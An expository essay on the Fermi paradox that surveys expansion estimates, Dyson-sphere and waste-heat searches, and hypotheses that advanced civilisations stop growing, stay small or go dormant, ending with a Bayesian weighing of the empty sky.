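Light-speed delays might keep a single mind from growing much beyond one star, but a civilisation could still take over others. Many of the galaxy's Earth-like planets are billions of years older than ours. If minds arose on some of them and usually kept growing, a few should have rebuilt whole galaxies by now. Astronomers see no sign of this, so perhaps advanced minds tend to stop growing.

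The puzzle behind this inference is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials.

### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that sending machines to every galaxy within reach would take surprisingly few resources. This makes it hard to dismiss the paradox on the grounds that travel between galaxies is too difficult.

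In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, robots take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and power stations that orbit the Sun. Each new collector supplies energy for mining more of the planet, so the work speeds up. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the work takes 31 years. The collectors then power the launch of small machines that can copy themselves from whatever material they find. They assume that such a machine would weigh 30 grams, and point out that a one-gram acorn already grows into a solar-powered tree that makes more acorns. In one version, each machine needs a 15-tonne fusion probe to slow it down from 80% of the speed of light. Sending two of these probes to each of 760 million galaxies would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output.

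The conclusion holds even if these figures are badly wrong. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is less than a millionth of the galaxy's age. Armstrong and Sandberg are less confident about their rockets and about intergalactic dust. If there were ten times as much coarse dust, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies. But a civilisation in the Milky Way could still spread across it, since a probe at 1% of the speed of light could make the crossing in ten million years.

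The same calculation in reverse shows that if civilisations had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies.

### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that used a large share of its galaxy's starlight would be hard to hide. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a swarm of collectors around a star, now known as a Dyson sphere, would absorb starlight and have to release that energy as heat, so the star would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in infrared.

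In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85% of the starlight into infrared, and only 50 that were bright enough in infrared that the figure could be above 50%. Those 50 are not good candidates, because dust around young stars glows in much the same way.

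Later searches looked for civilisations using smaller shares of a galaxy's starlight. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, examined 19,617 galaxies and concluded that at most about one in 6,200 could be converting a fifth of a typical galaxy's starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method leaves out galaxies with unusual infrared colours, which might be the ones with swarms. They studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of each. They tested their method by adding artificial swarms to the data. It could detect a swarm that used 4% or 5% of the light of a quiet old galaxy, but in a spiral full of young stars the swarm had to use about 20%. They found no signs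 of a swarm in any of the 129.

Colder swarms would glow at longer wavelengths. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) reports no galaxies wrapped in cold, opaque shells among the millions surveyed, although Curtis and colleagues note that this rules out only complete shells. Radio surveys also set a limit. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies contains civilisations whose combined radio output matches the power of a galaxy.

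For a while, the search for swarms around single stars looked more promising. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven small, dim ones that gave off more infrared than expected. Radio observations then showed that the infrared from one of them, candidate G, came from a distant galaxy almost behind it. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy behind each. They think similar galaxies could explain all seven.

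The other four are less certain. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of background objects near B and C, suggestive evidence for A and only marginal evidence for F. They also checked three newer candidates and found no obvious contamination in one, candidate I. This is little reason to think that I is a Dyson sphere, because their method also found no obvious contamination in D.

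We learn much more from these searches about civilisations that fill galaxies than about those that stop at one star. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on our part of the Milky Way. The astronomer would confidently detect humanity only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years. A complete swarm around the Sun alone would be about ten times too faint. The search of individual stars could detect much smaller projects, such as a swarm that captured a tenth of one star's light. But it started from stars detected in visible light, so it would have missed any star that a swarm hid completely, and it covered only about one in 40,000 of the Milky Way's stars.

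The heat a civilisation gives off is also a poor measure of how much it thinks. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) explains that this heat doesn't reveal how much energy each operation takes. A civilisation with more efficient computers could do far more thinking while giving off the same heat.

### Small, steady or asleep

Several proposals explain the absence of visible civilisations by supposing that advanced civilisations stay small. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (Ćirković and Bradbury, 2006) assumes that such civilisations care mainly about processing information. Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder place, and space gets colder away from the bright centre of the galaxy. In the outermost regions, a computer four times as far out would be at half the temperature and could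 erase twice as many bits with the same energy. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore expect advanced civilisations to move to the rim and live there as compact "city-states" instead of building empires. They would gain little by scattering their parts across the galaxy, because of the delays in sending signals between those parts.

The civilisations that Ćirković and Bradbury propose stop spreading but keep improving their intelligence. The proposal is based on a principle from the historian of science Steven Dick, that intelligence will be improved wherever it can be. If they are right, there could be many civilisations that are still getting smarter, even though we see no sign of them.

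The weakness of the proposal is that efficiency doesn't remove the desire for more energy. A mind on the rim could get more computing from its own star and still gain more by using the next one. Ćirković and Bradbury reply that engineering on a scale much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult and require a lot of resources. But part of their evidence is that nobody has seen an engineered galaxy, which is close to the fact they want to explain.

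Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research showing that when a city's population doubles, its output and energy use more than double. If this growth continued, demand would become infinite in a finite time, so the city must keep innovating to avoid running out of resources. Each innovation postpones the shortage for less time than the last. If crises come 64, 32, 16, 8 and then 4 years apart, and each solution takes five years to find, the civilisation copes for 120 years, but the next crisis arrives before it has a solution. Wong and Bartlett think that a planet that has become one connected global city will face this "burnout", and that its civilisation will then either collapse or see the danger in time and give up rapid growth for stability.

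A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that they underestimate a third possibility, in which growth continues with occasional reorganisation. The five years in the example are also not fixed. Machines that thought thousands of times faster than people might find solutions much sooner, at least where they needed no slow experiments, but they might also bring on the crises faster.

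Slow growth wouldn't keep a civilisation hidden for long either. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that we see nobody because exponential growth can't last, and slower-growing civilisations haven't spread far enough for us to notice. But spreading from one star to the galaxy's 200 billion takes only about 38 doublings. A civilisation that doubled its number of stars every ten million years would fill the galaxy in 380 million years, or about 3% of the galaxy's age. To stay small, it would have to stop growing almost completely.

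A third proposal is that advanced minds are waiting for the universe to cool as it expands. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that civilisations may have gathered what they need and gone dormant until computing takes less energy. With the same energy, they could eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as they can today. If this is right, growth in intelligence has been postponed, perhaps for trillions of years, rather than ended.

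Charles Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel make the physical objection in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that a computer doesn't have to dump its disorder into the cold background of space. The universe still contains a vast amount of matter that is far less disordered than it could be, and a computer can transfer its unwanted bits there, one for one. Erasing bits will take less energy later, but waiting doesn't create more of this matter. So a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible has no reason to sleep, though it might have other reasons to keep quiet.

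### A stop with almost no exceptions

Each of these explanations works only if it applies to nearly every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, that would do little to explain the empty sky. Out of a million civilisations, 10,000 would still expand, and a single one could fill a galaxy. The same is true if 99% choose to stay small. Similarly, one machine that keeps growing can come to outweigh 999 that stop.

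Every group within each civilisation would have to stay at home too. Armstrong and Sandberg list some that might not, including religious movements, space enthusiasts, and criminals or persecuted minorities who want to escape. A government that wanted to stop anyone from leaving might have to send its own probes ahead to police other galaxies. Even civilisations with no interest in expansion might claim territory because they feared others would.

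The galaxy could look empty without every civilisation choosing to stop. One early civilisation might have spread quietly and prevented all later ones from doing anything visible. We would then see no civilisations because a mind that had itself expanded had stopped the others. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

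A ceiling set by physics would also bind every civilisation. But a ceiling on intelligence could explain the silence only if it were very low. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires self-copying machines and a high degree of automation, which they think people could achieve within a few thousand years. Minds that levelled off anywhere from twice to a million times the human level could presumably manage it. A limit on space travel would explain the silence better. Perhaps no machine can survive a journey of thousands of years, in which case we can infer nothing from the silence about how intelligent any civilisation is.

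Disasters could also explain why we see no galactic civilisations only if they struck nearly every civilisation before it launched its first probes. An AI that destroyed its makers could launch probes of its own, so this kind of disaster would explain the absence only if the AI stayed at home too.

### Silence without stopping

The simplest alternative is that there are no other civilisations to see. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses, such as the share of planets on which life begins and the share of those on which intelligence evolves. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this hides how little anyone knows. Suppose the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and that civilisations arise, with equal probability, on either one in a million of them or one in a trillion trillion. The expected number of civilisations is about 500, but there is a 50%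 chance that the galaxy has none. When they account for the uncertainty, they find that we were never unlikely to be alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

Ćirković and Bradbury dislike explanations of this kind because they make the Earth special. They also point out that life appeared early in the Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily. But people could only have found themselves on a planet where a civilisation arose, however rare such planets are. And we can infer little from life's early start about how hard the later steps were, such as the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence. If travel between galaxies is easy, civilisations must be even rarer, because their rarity also has to explain why nobody came from millions of other galaxies. In the example above, though, one in a trillion trillion would be rare enough.

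Expanding civilisations may also exist whose light has not reached us yet. If one set out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light, its light would reach us after a billion years and its probes after about 1.1 billion (ignoring the expansion of the universe). We could see it coming for only about 110 million years. Before that we would see nothing, and afterwards there might be no room for a species like ours to evolve. At half the speed of light, we could see it coming for a billion years, so this explanation works best if expansion is very fast.

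Hanson and colleagues developed this idea in 2021. They argue that humans have appeared surprisingly early, because many stars will shine for far longer than the universe has existed. Our early appearance would make sense if expanding civilisations will fill the universe fairly soon and leave no room for later ones. The argument depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support life like ours, which nobody knows.

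The physicist S. Jay Olson reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), he reasons that if some civilisations spread between galaxies, they must be rare, because the Milky Way is untouched. In nearly all the plausible scenarios he considers, the nearest visible one would be far outside our cosmic neighbourhood. Other civilisations might fill one galaxy and go no further. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) estimates that fewer than ten of these single-galaxy civilisations would be visible even in principle if those that spread between galaxies expand fast, and perhaps 100 if they expand slowly. The observable universe contains well over 100 billion galaxies, so a survey of 100,000 would almost certainly miss them.

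### How much the silence should count

Suppose that before looking at the sky, someone gives a 10% chance to the view that almost all advanced civilisations stop spreading. We should see no civilisations if that view is true, but we might also see none if it is false, because they are rare or too far away. The more likely we would be to see none even if the view were false, the less seeing none should raise this person's estimate above 10%.

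| Chance of an empty sky even if civilisations usually spread | Chance that almost all stop, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

People who find the silence alarming assume that the galaxy should be full of life, which puts them near the top of the table. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give good reasons for choosing a much lower row. If the odds of a galaxy full of life are even, the empty sky raises the chance from 10% to 18% that almost all civilisations stop. That is a noticeable increase, but the opposite view remains far more likely.

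Even this increase applies only to the claim that civilisations stop *spreading*. It is shared among several explanations, including that civilisations collapse, can't cross space, are waiting, or live on the cold rim of a galaxy and keep getting smarter. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore weaker evidence for a plateau in intelligence than the table suggests.
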